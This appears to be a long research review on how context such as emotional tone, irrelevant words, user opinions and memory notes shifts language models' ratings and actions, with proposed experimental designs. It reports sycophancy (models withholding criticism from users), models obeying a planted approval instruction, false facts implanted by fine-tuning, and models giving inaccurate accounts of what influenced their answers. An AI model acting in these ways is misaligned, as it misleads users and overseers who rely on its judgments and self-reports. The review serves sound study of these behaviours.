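The best-known test with irrelevant text concerns topics, not tone. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave 13 GPT and Llama models prompts such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", which GPT-4o completed with "eucalyptus leaves". They called this semantic leakage. For each of 109 prompts, they also ran a control without the irrelevant word, then used text-similarity software to measure which completion was closer in meaning to that word. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the completion of the prompt with the word was closer, with ties counting as half. If the word had no effect, the Leak-Rate would be about 50%. Scores ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the software.

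A Leak-Rate measures how often answers move towards the irrelevant word, but not how far. It also overstates how many answers the word affects, because half of the unaffected answers will be closer to the word by chance. GPT-4o's Leak-Rate of 77% on one similarity measure is what we would see if the word affected 54% of its answers and half of the other 46% were closer to it by chance.

Making models larger doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a 2025 scaling analysis in which larger models leaked more. This fits Liu and Chu's finding that larger models copy less from the context but draw more on its general character.

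One explanation for leakage is that the model builds a profile of the person, inferring, for example, that someone who likes koalas might eat what koalas eat. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by giving the irrelevant interest to someone else: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. Gender stereotypes had a similar effect. After reading that someone had walked past a place such as a flower shop, models called the person female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% after a neutral sentence. Being near the stereotyped thing had 73% of the effect of engaging with it.

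Chen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a concept is enough to produce the effect. Their results count against the explanation that the model builds a profile of Michael, but it could still be inferring something about the document. A story that mentions koalas once is more likely than most to mention eucalyptus later, regardless of which character is eating.

To test tone in the same way, an experimenter could have a model praise or criticise a holiday resort and then rate Putin. The first subject has to be different enough from Putin that the model won't compare the two, since praise of another politician might make Putin look worse. The grocery-shopping and gambling experiments came close to this design with upsetting text, but their results conflicted. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models judge balanced evidence after text meant to induce anger or sadness, and found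 no difference between the two in how much the models relied on stereotypes. Both emotions are negative, so that comparison can't show whether a negative tone matters.

### Emotional text around the same facts

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, had eight models make decisions governed by explicit rules. In one case, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. One version of the prompt adds the applicant's story of hardship and danger, and another adds a passage of about the same length on a topic such as a botanical garden. A third version changes the evidence by raising the score to 700.

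The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4), and more intense stories did not have a larger effect. When the evidence changed, the models made the correct new decision 82.2% of the time. Most of the failures came from two appeals over university grades, where the models had to judge whether a student's documentation was good enough. So the decisions changed with the evidence but not with the emotional content, as belief-like updating requires. Seven of the eight models also obeyed a planted instruction to approve the application regardless, so they were not simply ignoring everything except the case facts.

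The result applies to a narrow kind of decision, though, in which a threshold usually settles the answer. Context moves settled answers by fewer percentage points than uncertain ones. The stories are also an ambiguous test of valence, because a story of hardship is negative in tone but supports a favourable decision, so the effects of tone and sympathy could cancel out. Emotional appeals seem to have more influence where no threshold settles the answer. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that emotional statements could help or hurt defendants with simulated jurors, much as they can with real ones.

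Chun and Elkins added emotional text to the evidence but did not reword the evidence. A stricter test would compare "the treatment helped 60 of 100 patients" with an emotional version such as "the treatment gave 60 of 100 desperate patients their lives back". The second sentence also implies that the patients were sicker and the benefit greater, so the two versions differ in more than tone. Before using such pairs, an experimenter would need independent readers to confirm that both versions support the same conclusion equally well.

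### Strong and weak evidence

Qi and Lerman varied the evidence itself in *Confident but Conflicted*, the study of 12 health claims. Each model rated a claim on a seven-point scale and then wrote a counter-claim to its own position. Qi and Lerman then gave the model this counter-claim in 16 versions, each pairing one of four sources with one of four kinds of evidence. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people with no control group to a replicated randomised trial with 8,200.

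Their main measure, Trust Elasticity, is

TE = (shift towards the counter-claim) / (a × e),

where a and e are the levels of authority and evidence, each from 1 to 4. The division makes the results hard to read. Grok-3's scores on a claim about the ketogenic diet fall steadily as the source and evidence improve, starting from 2.00 for the Reddit user with the pilot study. Multiplied back, they imply a shift of about two points in every version. Grok moved just as far for a stranger's tiny study as for the WHO's large trial, so on this claim its rating followed neither authority nor evidence.

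The Reddit user with the pilot study moved Llama-3.3-70B six points, the full length of the scale, on a claim about stretching before exercise. The paper's appendix describes this as a backfire, meaning a move away from the counter-claim. But under the paper's definition a backfire can't exceed three points, so Llama must have been persuaded.

The division also affects the finding that clearly false claims persuaded almost none of the models. A shift of one point in all 16 versions would give an average TE of only 0.27. Llama's average on the false claims was 0.26, equivalent to a shift of about one point, while Qwen3.5-9B's was 0.02, so it barely shifted.

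Source authority had a clearer effect in some models than in others. With weak evidence, a more authoritative source moved GPT-4o further in about 75% of comparisons, averaged over the 12 claims, compared with about 34% for Llama. Giving the WHO more weight than an anonymous stranger is reasonable, so GPT-4o's pattern looks more like belief updating than Llama's does.

The tone wasn't quite constant, however. The prompt described the pilot study's result as "loosely associated" and mentioned its limitations, but described the large trial as establishing "a direct causal link". A model that responded to confident wording would therefore have appeared to respond to good evidence. Describing the pilot study confidently and the trial cautiously would separate the effect of wording from the effect of evidence.

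### Three tests of rational updating

Even if evidence moves a model's answer, it may move it too far or not far enough. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to the claim that a reform lowered inflation. A forthcoming study will support the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, a supportive study should raise the probability to

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.67.

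An unsupportive study should lower it to 0.25. Warm or cold language in the study shouldn't change either number.

The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either. Suppose a separate critical report is half as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The supportive study triples the odds and the critical report halves them, so the probability ends at 50% whichever the model reads first.

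The martingale property, which Falck and colleagues tested with coin flips, applies here before the study comes out. The chance of a supportive result is 0.36, so the expected probability afterwards is 0.36 × 0.67 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.40, the same as before the study. Either result will change the model's estimate, but the expected change is zero. If it weren't, the estimate should have changed already.

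Whoever told GPT-4o which essay to write could predict which way its rating of Putin would move, which violates the spirit of this rule. The rule doesn't strictly apply because the ratings aren't probabilities, but a coherent reasoner still wouldn't let someone else's choice of assignment determine which way it revised its rating.

### How models do on these tests

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the update each model made with the one Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own probabilities. The two correlated in every model, at 0.74 in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the correlation rose with model size. But all the models updated too little. Llama's updates were on average about 46% of the correct size in log-odds, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 2.9.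 These were base models with at most about 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to large assistants.

Reasoning makes a large difference when the problem supplies the numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, with all the probabilities given in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal only when it ran code.

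An essay about Putin supplies no such probabilities, so a model cannot make a comparable calculation. When Zheng and colleagues turned on Qwen's thinking mode for everyday decisions, favourable accounts influenced it more. A model may be able to apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still misjudge how much weight a piece of praise deserves.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for related events followed consistency rules, such as adding up properly. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios produced contradictions for almost every model and rule. When they asked the questions together, Gemini's answers were contradictory in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one. The models could fit new answers to the earlier ones because those were in the context window. Consistency within one conversation is therefore weak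 evidence of a stable belief.

Models often fail the order test:

- In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), reordering the text changed the judgments of two 27-billion-parameter models by 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points. Even a sham intervention, included as a control, cut these figures to 16.0 and 11.7.
- *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that the same piece of evidence moved stated beliefs further when it came first.
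- *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found the opposite preference, with models relying more on whichever source stood closest to the question.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that such failures are a matter of degree, since a model's predictions can be close to Bayesian when averaged over many orders, even if they are less so for any single order. A study that gives a model both praise and criticism should therefore use both orders and average the results. Long conversations may need even more care, because *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updates became less Bayesian as an interaction went on.

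For the martingale property, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at how models' views change while they reason. A second model read the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed at each step, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε,

where b_prior is the belief before a step, Δb is the change and ε is the error. The Martingale Score is β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means that models tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call entrenchment. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. At 0.103, a model that starts at 0.8 moves about 0.05 further up in one step than a model that starts at 0.3.

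Random error in the scores is unlikely to explain this. If a belief score is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower, which pushes β₁ below zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) discusses this bias in a similar test. A more plausible alternative is that the model writes cautiously at first and states its conclusion firmly at the end, which would spread the scores outwards even if its view never changed.

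The Martingale Score would also miss a pure effect of tone. Suppose praise raises every belief by 0.2, regardless of its starting value. Then β₁ is zero and the whole shift appears in the constant, β₀. An experimenter could test for this effect by estimating β₀ separately after praise and after criticism and comparing the two.

### An opinion from the user or from a stranger

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that agrees more with a claim after the user endorses it isn't always being sycophantic. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, controlled for this by attributing the same opinion to a stranger. They asked models for probabilities about moral judgments, cultural norms and how conversations would end, using prompts that contained no opinion, a named stranger's opinion, or the user's opinion. They counted only the difference between the probabilities in the user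 and stranger conditions as the effect of the user.

In GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.40, enough to move a probability from 50% to 60%. A stranger's opinion raised them about 80% as much. In Llama 3.2 3B, the user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.55, while a stranger's slightly lowered them. The two models would look similar in an experiment that tested only the user's opinion, but only Llama's shift depended mainly on the opinion being the user's.

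The control can make the estimate of sycophancy too low or too high. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only one stranger's opinion may suggest that the user shares it, so some sycophancy could remain in the baseline. A user may also know more about the case than a stranger does, which would justify some of the extra weight given to the user's opinion.

### The same story as the user's own

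Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, applied the same idea to criticism of the user's behaviour. They took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion. Seven models responded to each post twice, first as an account by an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labelled the judgments, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample.

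When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often withheld that judgment from the user, at rates from 27.7% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% in Llama 3.3 70B. Shifts towards harsher judgments were much rarer. Claude made none, but it had few chances to because it had cleared the narrator in only about 12 posts.

The post was identical in both conditions, so its tone and evidence can't explain the difference. But besides presenting the story as someone else's, the narrator version asked the model to comment on the person's actions, while the user version contained only the post. Some models may have withheld criticism because the user version didn't ask for a judgment. Adding the same request to both versions would show whether they did.

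### Why distress made the judgments milder

Li and colleagues then added a line to the system prompt about how the user had been feeling. Mentioning loneliness raised the rate at which models withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. If negative text made later evaluations more negative, sad or lonely users should have received harsher judgments.

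Joy and loneliness both softened the judgments, so most of the change can't have come from valence. The two figures average a rise of about 10 points, and valence accounts for each one's distance of roughly 2.5 points from that average, in the opposite direction from the simple prediction. The baseline included no information about the user, so adding a neutral line, such as one about the user having been travelling, would show how much of the common rise any personal detail can produce.

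The researchers suggest that models treat negative feelings as a sign of vulnerability and hold back criticism. Text prediction could produce the same behaviour, because people usually comfort someone who is distressed, which makes gentle words more likely after sad ones. The user's sadness was about their life, not the action being judged, so the result is evidence against the idea that negative tone makes later evaluations more negative whatever the topic. Criticism of an action could still lower a later rating of that action.

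A milder reply wasn't necessarily more favourable, either. On the unpopular opinions, negative feelings mostly made models avoid taking a position. For posts that GPT-4o had disagreed with when the opinion was presented as a narrator's, telling it that the user was angry raised the share of evasive replies by 63.2 percentage points. There were fewer than 40 such posts, so this is a change in about 24 replies. Requiring a rating from 1 to 7 would show whether the model's evaluation had become more favourable or the model had only stopped giving one.

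Claude withheld criticism of the user's actions 16 percentage points more often when the user had mentioned their distress earlier in the conversation, but its responses changed little when the system prompt described the distress instead.

Distress can be a reason to judge someone less harshly, so sycophancy still isn't the only possible explanation. A lonely person who snaps at a friend may deserve more understanding, whether or not they are the one asking. The missing condition would describe the narrator, instead of the user, as lonely or distressed. If the narrator's distress softened the judgment as much as the user's did, the models would be treating distress as a mitigating circumstance. A larger effect for the user would suggest that the models soften their judgments to please or protect the person reading the reply.

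## Whether the change reaches actions, related questions and later conversations

An essay could raise a model's rating of Putin without changing anything else. If the essay changed something like a belief, the model's actions and its answers to related questions should shift too. Researchers can check whether the shift lasts through later events in the conversation, and whether the model can identify the cause.

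| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model a task in which its view should affect what it does | The change goes beyond ratings, though tone can influence actions too | The change may be limited to ratings, or the task may leave little room for the view to matter |
| Ask about things the earlier text did not mention | Something broader than the text's wording has carried over | The change is narrow, or the new questions are not closely enough related |
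| Add other material before the question | The earlier text still has influence | Its influence has faded or the new material has cancelled it |
| Delete the earlier text | Something else, such as a saved note, has kept the change | Nothing about the cause, because any change held only in the context would disappear |
| Ask the model what moved it | The report is useful if the model rarely names things that had no influence | The text may still have moved the answer |

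### Persuasion, debate, reading and research

Geng and colleagues compared changes in what models say with changes in what they do. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a question. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's position using facts, values, social norms, empathy or the support of respected figures. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and another would refuse.

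Two further tasks had no persuasive intent. Models read and summarised one of 14 political texts, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* or Karl Marx's *Capital*, or researched it on the web. They then chose between supporting and opposing statements on 51 political questions. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of actions:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
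|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

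Models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Doing research changed stated beliefs less than reading did, perhaps because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries.

Some actions were descriptions of what the model would do, for example as a city official deciding whether to allow a protest performance. For the political questions, the model used tools. In one task it approved or denied entry to a traveller without documents at a border checkpoint, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which political position the decision implied. Denying entry counted as support for stricter immigration controls, although someone who wants looser controls might still enforce the existing rules.

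### How closely words and actions agreed

According to the paper's abstract, changes in behaviour align with changes in stated belief. By contrast, Geng's AIhub summary, *The malleable mind* (2026), emphasises that an agent can deny that its position has changed while acting differently. GPT-5's research results seem to fit Geng's point, since 1.7% of its stated beliefs changed but 9.9% of its actions did.

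Some of those actions may have changed by chance. The experiments had no condition in which a model answered twice with nothing, or only a non-political text, in between. Geng and colleagues tested whether the share of changed answers was above zero, but that share can't be negative, so any randomness in the answers would raise it.

Comparing the two kinds of political text gives a rough idea of the random variation. The models leaned progressive to begin with, so progressive texts had fewer answers to change. Averaging the paper's results for the seven conservative and seven progressive texts in the reading task gives these percentages:

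| Model | Beliefs changed, conservative texts | Beliefs changed, progressive texts | Actions changed, conservative texts | Actions changed, progressive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27 | 9 | 23 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 11 | 30 | 26 |
| Grok 4 | 34 | 20 | 48 | 17 |

Grok's actions depended on what it had read. Gemini's actions changed about as often whichever text it read, which looks more like ordinary variation between runs. Across the 14 texts, the correlation between changes in belief and changes in action was about 0.8 for Claude and Grok, 0.6 for GPT-5 and zero for Gemini. Gemini's high rate of changed actions is therefore poor evidence of a hidden change of view. The paper's totals also warrant some caution, because Grok's rate of changed actions averages 32.5% across the individual texts but is given as 23.3% in the main table.

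Models' words and actions can differ even without any earlier text. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated values differed from their choices. The measured gap also depends on the answer options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when models could give neutral answers about their values, their stated values agreed better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios. Allowing neutral answers in the scenarios as well reduced the correlation to around zero or below. An experimenter therefore needs the same answer options before and after the essay, and a baseline for both the rating and the action.

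### Which of these shifts could be valence alone

Valence alone poorly explains the debate results. The model argued for its original position and its opponent argued against it, so the context contained text favouring both sides, yet GPT-5 changed its position more than half the time. The last speaker's tone might have had more influence, but the opponent's arguments are a more plausible explanation.

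One-sided persuasion is harder to interpret because its tone and arguments favor the same side. Facts changed GPT-5's choice between two statements more often than appeals to values did (72.7% against 60.8%), but on the 0-to-100 scale, appeals to values shifted its answers more (35.6 points against 29.4). The persuaders' messages could also have differed in tone, so neither comparison isolates the effect of facts.

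In the reading task, the models moved towards the politics of the text, which general positivity can't explain. The statements beginning "support" included both progressive positions, such as stricter gun control, and conservative ones, such as the death penalty, so a model that had simply become more positive would have supported more of both. The shifts could still come from positive or negative associations with a political side, from the book's arguments, or from an inference that the document's author is conservative. The prompt also asked for a summary that captured the "spirit" of the text, so the model had just written its own version of the author's view.

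Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of specific information from that of the text's general character by replacing the sentences most relevant to each political question with a placeholder. With three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text and the same share when 200 relevant sentences were missing, so those sentences weren't necessary for the shift. But the 50 most relevant sentences on their own also changed 90% of answers, which makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that broad framing, rather than relevant information, is mainly responsible. Both the text with sentences removed and the 50 sentences alone also kept some of the author's tone.

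No one has yet tested a text with the same facts and the opposite political attitude. Until someone does, valence alone, in this narrower sense, could explain the reading results, but mostly not the debate results.

### Spread to related questions

The reading experiment partly tested whether the change spread to other topics, since Edmund Burke's book on the French Revolution doesn't discuss banning TikTok. A stricter test uses questions whose answers should change if a specific claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran such tests with 24 false facts, including the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

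Putting a false claim in the system prompt was enough to make the model use it in these tasks. But the model often abandoned the claim when Slocum and colleagues told it to reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had another model argue against it. Applying a claim to other questions is therefore weak evidence that a model believes it, because the model can follow the claim's implications while treating it as an assumption supplied by the prompt.

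An experiment could show a model an essay praising Putin's economic policies, then ask it to forecast Russian inflation to test whether the shift follows from the essay's claims. The experiment also needs a question that those claims aren't relevant to, such as one about Russian ballet. If both answers become more favourable to Russia, some of the shift probably comes from tone or a general association with the country.

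### Intervening material and deletion

Earlier text often loses influence as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found traces of the user's emotion in two small models' internal states, which faded over the next few hundred tokens as the models replied. Traces of anger and fear lasted longer than those of joy and surprise. The effect of an essay's tone might fade similarly, but Geng and colleagues measured their shifts immediately and left persistence to future work.

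Adding neutral filler won't show whether the essay's tone or its evidence caused the shift, because both may lose influence as the text gets longer. Adding text that targets one of them would be more informative. A critical passage with no new facts should weaken a shift caused by favourable tone, while a dry correction of the essay's main factual claim should weaken one caused by evidence.

If the essay is deleted, a model with fixed weights and no stored memory goes back to its fresh-context answers, so deletion is not a stronger test of whether the model has changed its mind. Suppose a model suggests one diagnosis, reads a blood test that rules it out and suggests another. If the blood test and the discussion of it are then deleted, the model will tend to suggest the first diagnosis again, even though its revision was reasonable. A change caused by flattery would also disappear, so deletion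 can't show whether a change was reasonable.

Deleting only part of the context is more useful. An experimenter could replace the essay with a dry list of its factual claims, or remove the essay and keep only the model's later explanation of its rating. If the rating stays high with the list alone, the essay's tone isn't needed to keep it high.

### Memory notes and further training

A product with memory can carry a shift into a new conversation, usually by putting stored notes back into the context window, so deleting the notes removes their effect. *PersistBench* (2026), for example, places the notes before the question in the new prompt.

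Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two agent systems that write their own notes. In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and promoted a method called Sentimental Archiving. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept any notes, and asked for a decluttering guide for somebody else. Across 1,600 tasks per model and system, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were already more inclined to accept. But when one model was strongly instructed not to save the claim, it relied on the claim only as often as in runs without a saved note, which is better evidence that the notes affect later answers.

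Notes that a memory system saves from a conversation can shift a model's later answers more than the conversation itself. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken moral view, then counted how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one that view supported. The rate was 5.7% with the full conversation in the context window, but 18.1% to 41.2% with notes from three commercial memory systems. The notes often kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's objections. A shift in the next session may therefore be a new effect of a misleading summary rather than one that persisted from the original conversation.

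A test of whether a remark affects later conversations should use an otherwise identical earlier chat without the remark as its control. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often assistants left important information out of later answers after storing a passing remark as a trait. For Gemini, the remark and the resulting notes raised this rate by 14 percentage points compared with no earlier chat, but by only 3 points compared with the same chat without the remark. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant.

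Further training can make a change last without any text in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treated a false fact as true. The models usually kept asserting plausible false facts when challenged, and their internal representations of these facts often resembled those of real knowledge. False facts that contradicted basic science were more fragile. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

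Training can also make a model's response to a fact in the prompt look more like belief, so the difference between prompts and training isn't absolute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat text in a special "facts" tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, the model used the tagged fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. It still abandoned the fact under pressure more often than models trained on a particular fact, and deleting the tag still removed the fact.

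### Can the model say what moved it?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, compared what 11 frontier models said had influenced their answers with what actually had. Each model answered 1,708 factual questions with a user's tentative suggestion in the prompt, and ended by naming any supplied information it had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in those four runs.

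Nine of the 11 models credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced them, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (17%). GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

GPT-6.1 Sol credited 17% of influential suggestions and 4% of the others, so its denial is only weak evidence that a suggestion had no influence. If we start with a 50% chance that a suggestion influenced the model, a statement crediting it raises the chance to 0.17/(0.17 + 0.04) = 81%. A statement that doesn't credit it lowers the chance only to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.96) = 46%.

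Models sometimes report their sources reliably. Before Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B, it almost always named the prompt as the source when it went along with a false fact in their tag. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the same model acknowledged only 6% of the user suggestions that influenced it. A labelled fact that contradicts the model's existing knowledge is easier to notice than a user suggestion, and Sutradhar and Roger also counted mentions in the model's reasoning, which users may not see.

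The essay may be the cause of a high rating for Putin even if GPT-4o's stated reason is his economic record. The essay's influence could be harder to identify than that of a suggested answer, because an essay can affect a rating without containing it. Zhou and colleagues tested only factual questions, so we can't apply their percentages directly to political opinions. But their results are a good reason to check a model's explanation before accepting it.

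The same applies to a model's assurance that it has ignored an earlier text. A model told to ignore a text fully complies only if it gives the answer it would have given without the text. Zhou and colleagues told open models to name information only if their answer would have changed without it, and this didn't improve the models' reports. Resisting an influence and reporting it may be separate abilities, so telling a model to ignore a text could still reduce the shift in its answers. Deleting the text and asking again is a good way to test whether the text influenced the answer, though a poor way to test what the model believes.

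### A worked design for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a model came to view Putin more favourably because it chose to praise him. The following design uses 14 conditions:

- One fresh context contains only the final question, and another condition starts with a neutral essay.
- Eight conditions combine praise or criticism of Putin, the model or another AI as the author, and a choice or a random assignment of sides.
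- Two conditions contain praise or criticism of a holiday resort.
- Two conditions replace the essays about Putin with dry lists of their favourable or critical factual claims.

The researcher saves a set of essays beforehand and uses the same ones for both authors and both ways of deciding the side. In every prompt, the researcher explains that a collection needs essays on both sides, then states either that the writer picked a side or that a coin toss decided it. The two versions are equally polite and about the same length. Except in the fresh context, a random half of the conversations also include a statement that the user likes Putin, and the other half include a statement that the user dislikes him.

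Each conversation is then split into two copies. In one, the model rates Putin, and in the other it divides 100 hours of fact-checking among announcements by ten governments. If the model views Putin more favourably, it should give Russia fewer hours, so a general drift towards higher numbers would not be mistaken for approval. With 120 conversations per condition, the experiment needs 1,680 conversations and 3,360 final answers.

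The holiday-resort essays test whether tone spreads across subjects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that emotional introductions changed accuracy only slightly on average. But unrelated text can affect actions, as it did in the grocery-shopping experiment from *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making*. A change in the fact-checking hours therefore isn't enough to show that a belief has changed.

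| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Carried-over tone | The essays produce a similar gap whoever wrote them and however the side was decided, while the lists produce little or none. A gap after the resort essays would suggest a general effect of tone. |
| Persuasion by content | The lists produce most of the gap, whoever wrote the essays. |
| Commitment | Choice widens the gap more for the model's own essays than for another AI's. |
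| Sycophancy | Ratings follow the opinion attributed to the user, whatever the essay argues. |
| Role-play | The model's own essays shift its ratings more, with or without a choice, but the effect disappears in the fact-checking task, which gives it a new role. |
| Belief-like updating | The lists shift both ratings and hours, related forecasts change too, and correcting a central claim reverses the shift in proportion to its importance. |

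More than one pattern can appear at once. For example, the gap in ratings might be 1.5 points after the model's own chosen essays, 1.2 after its own assigned essays, 1.2 after another AI's essays (chosen or assigned), 1.0 after the lists and 0.1 after the resort essays. The commitment effect would then be (1.5 − 1.2) − (1.2 − 1.2) = 0.3 points. The lists alone would produce two thirds of the largest gap, so most of the shift wouldn't require the model to have written anything. If the hours for Russia stayed the same in every condition, the result would support a change in ratings but not a wider change of view.
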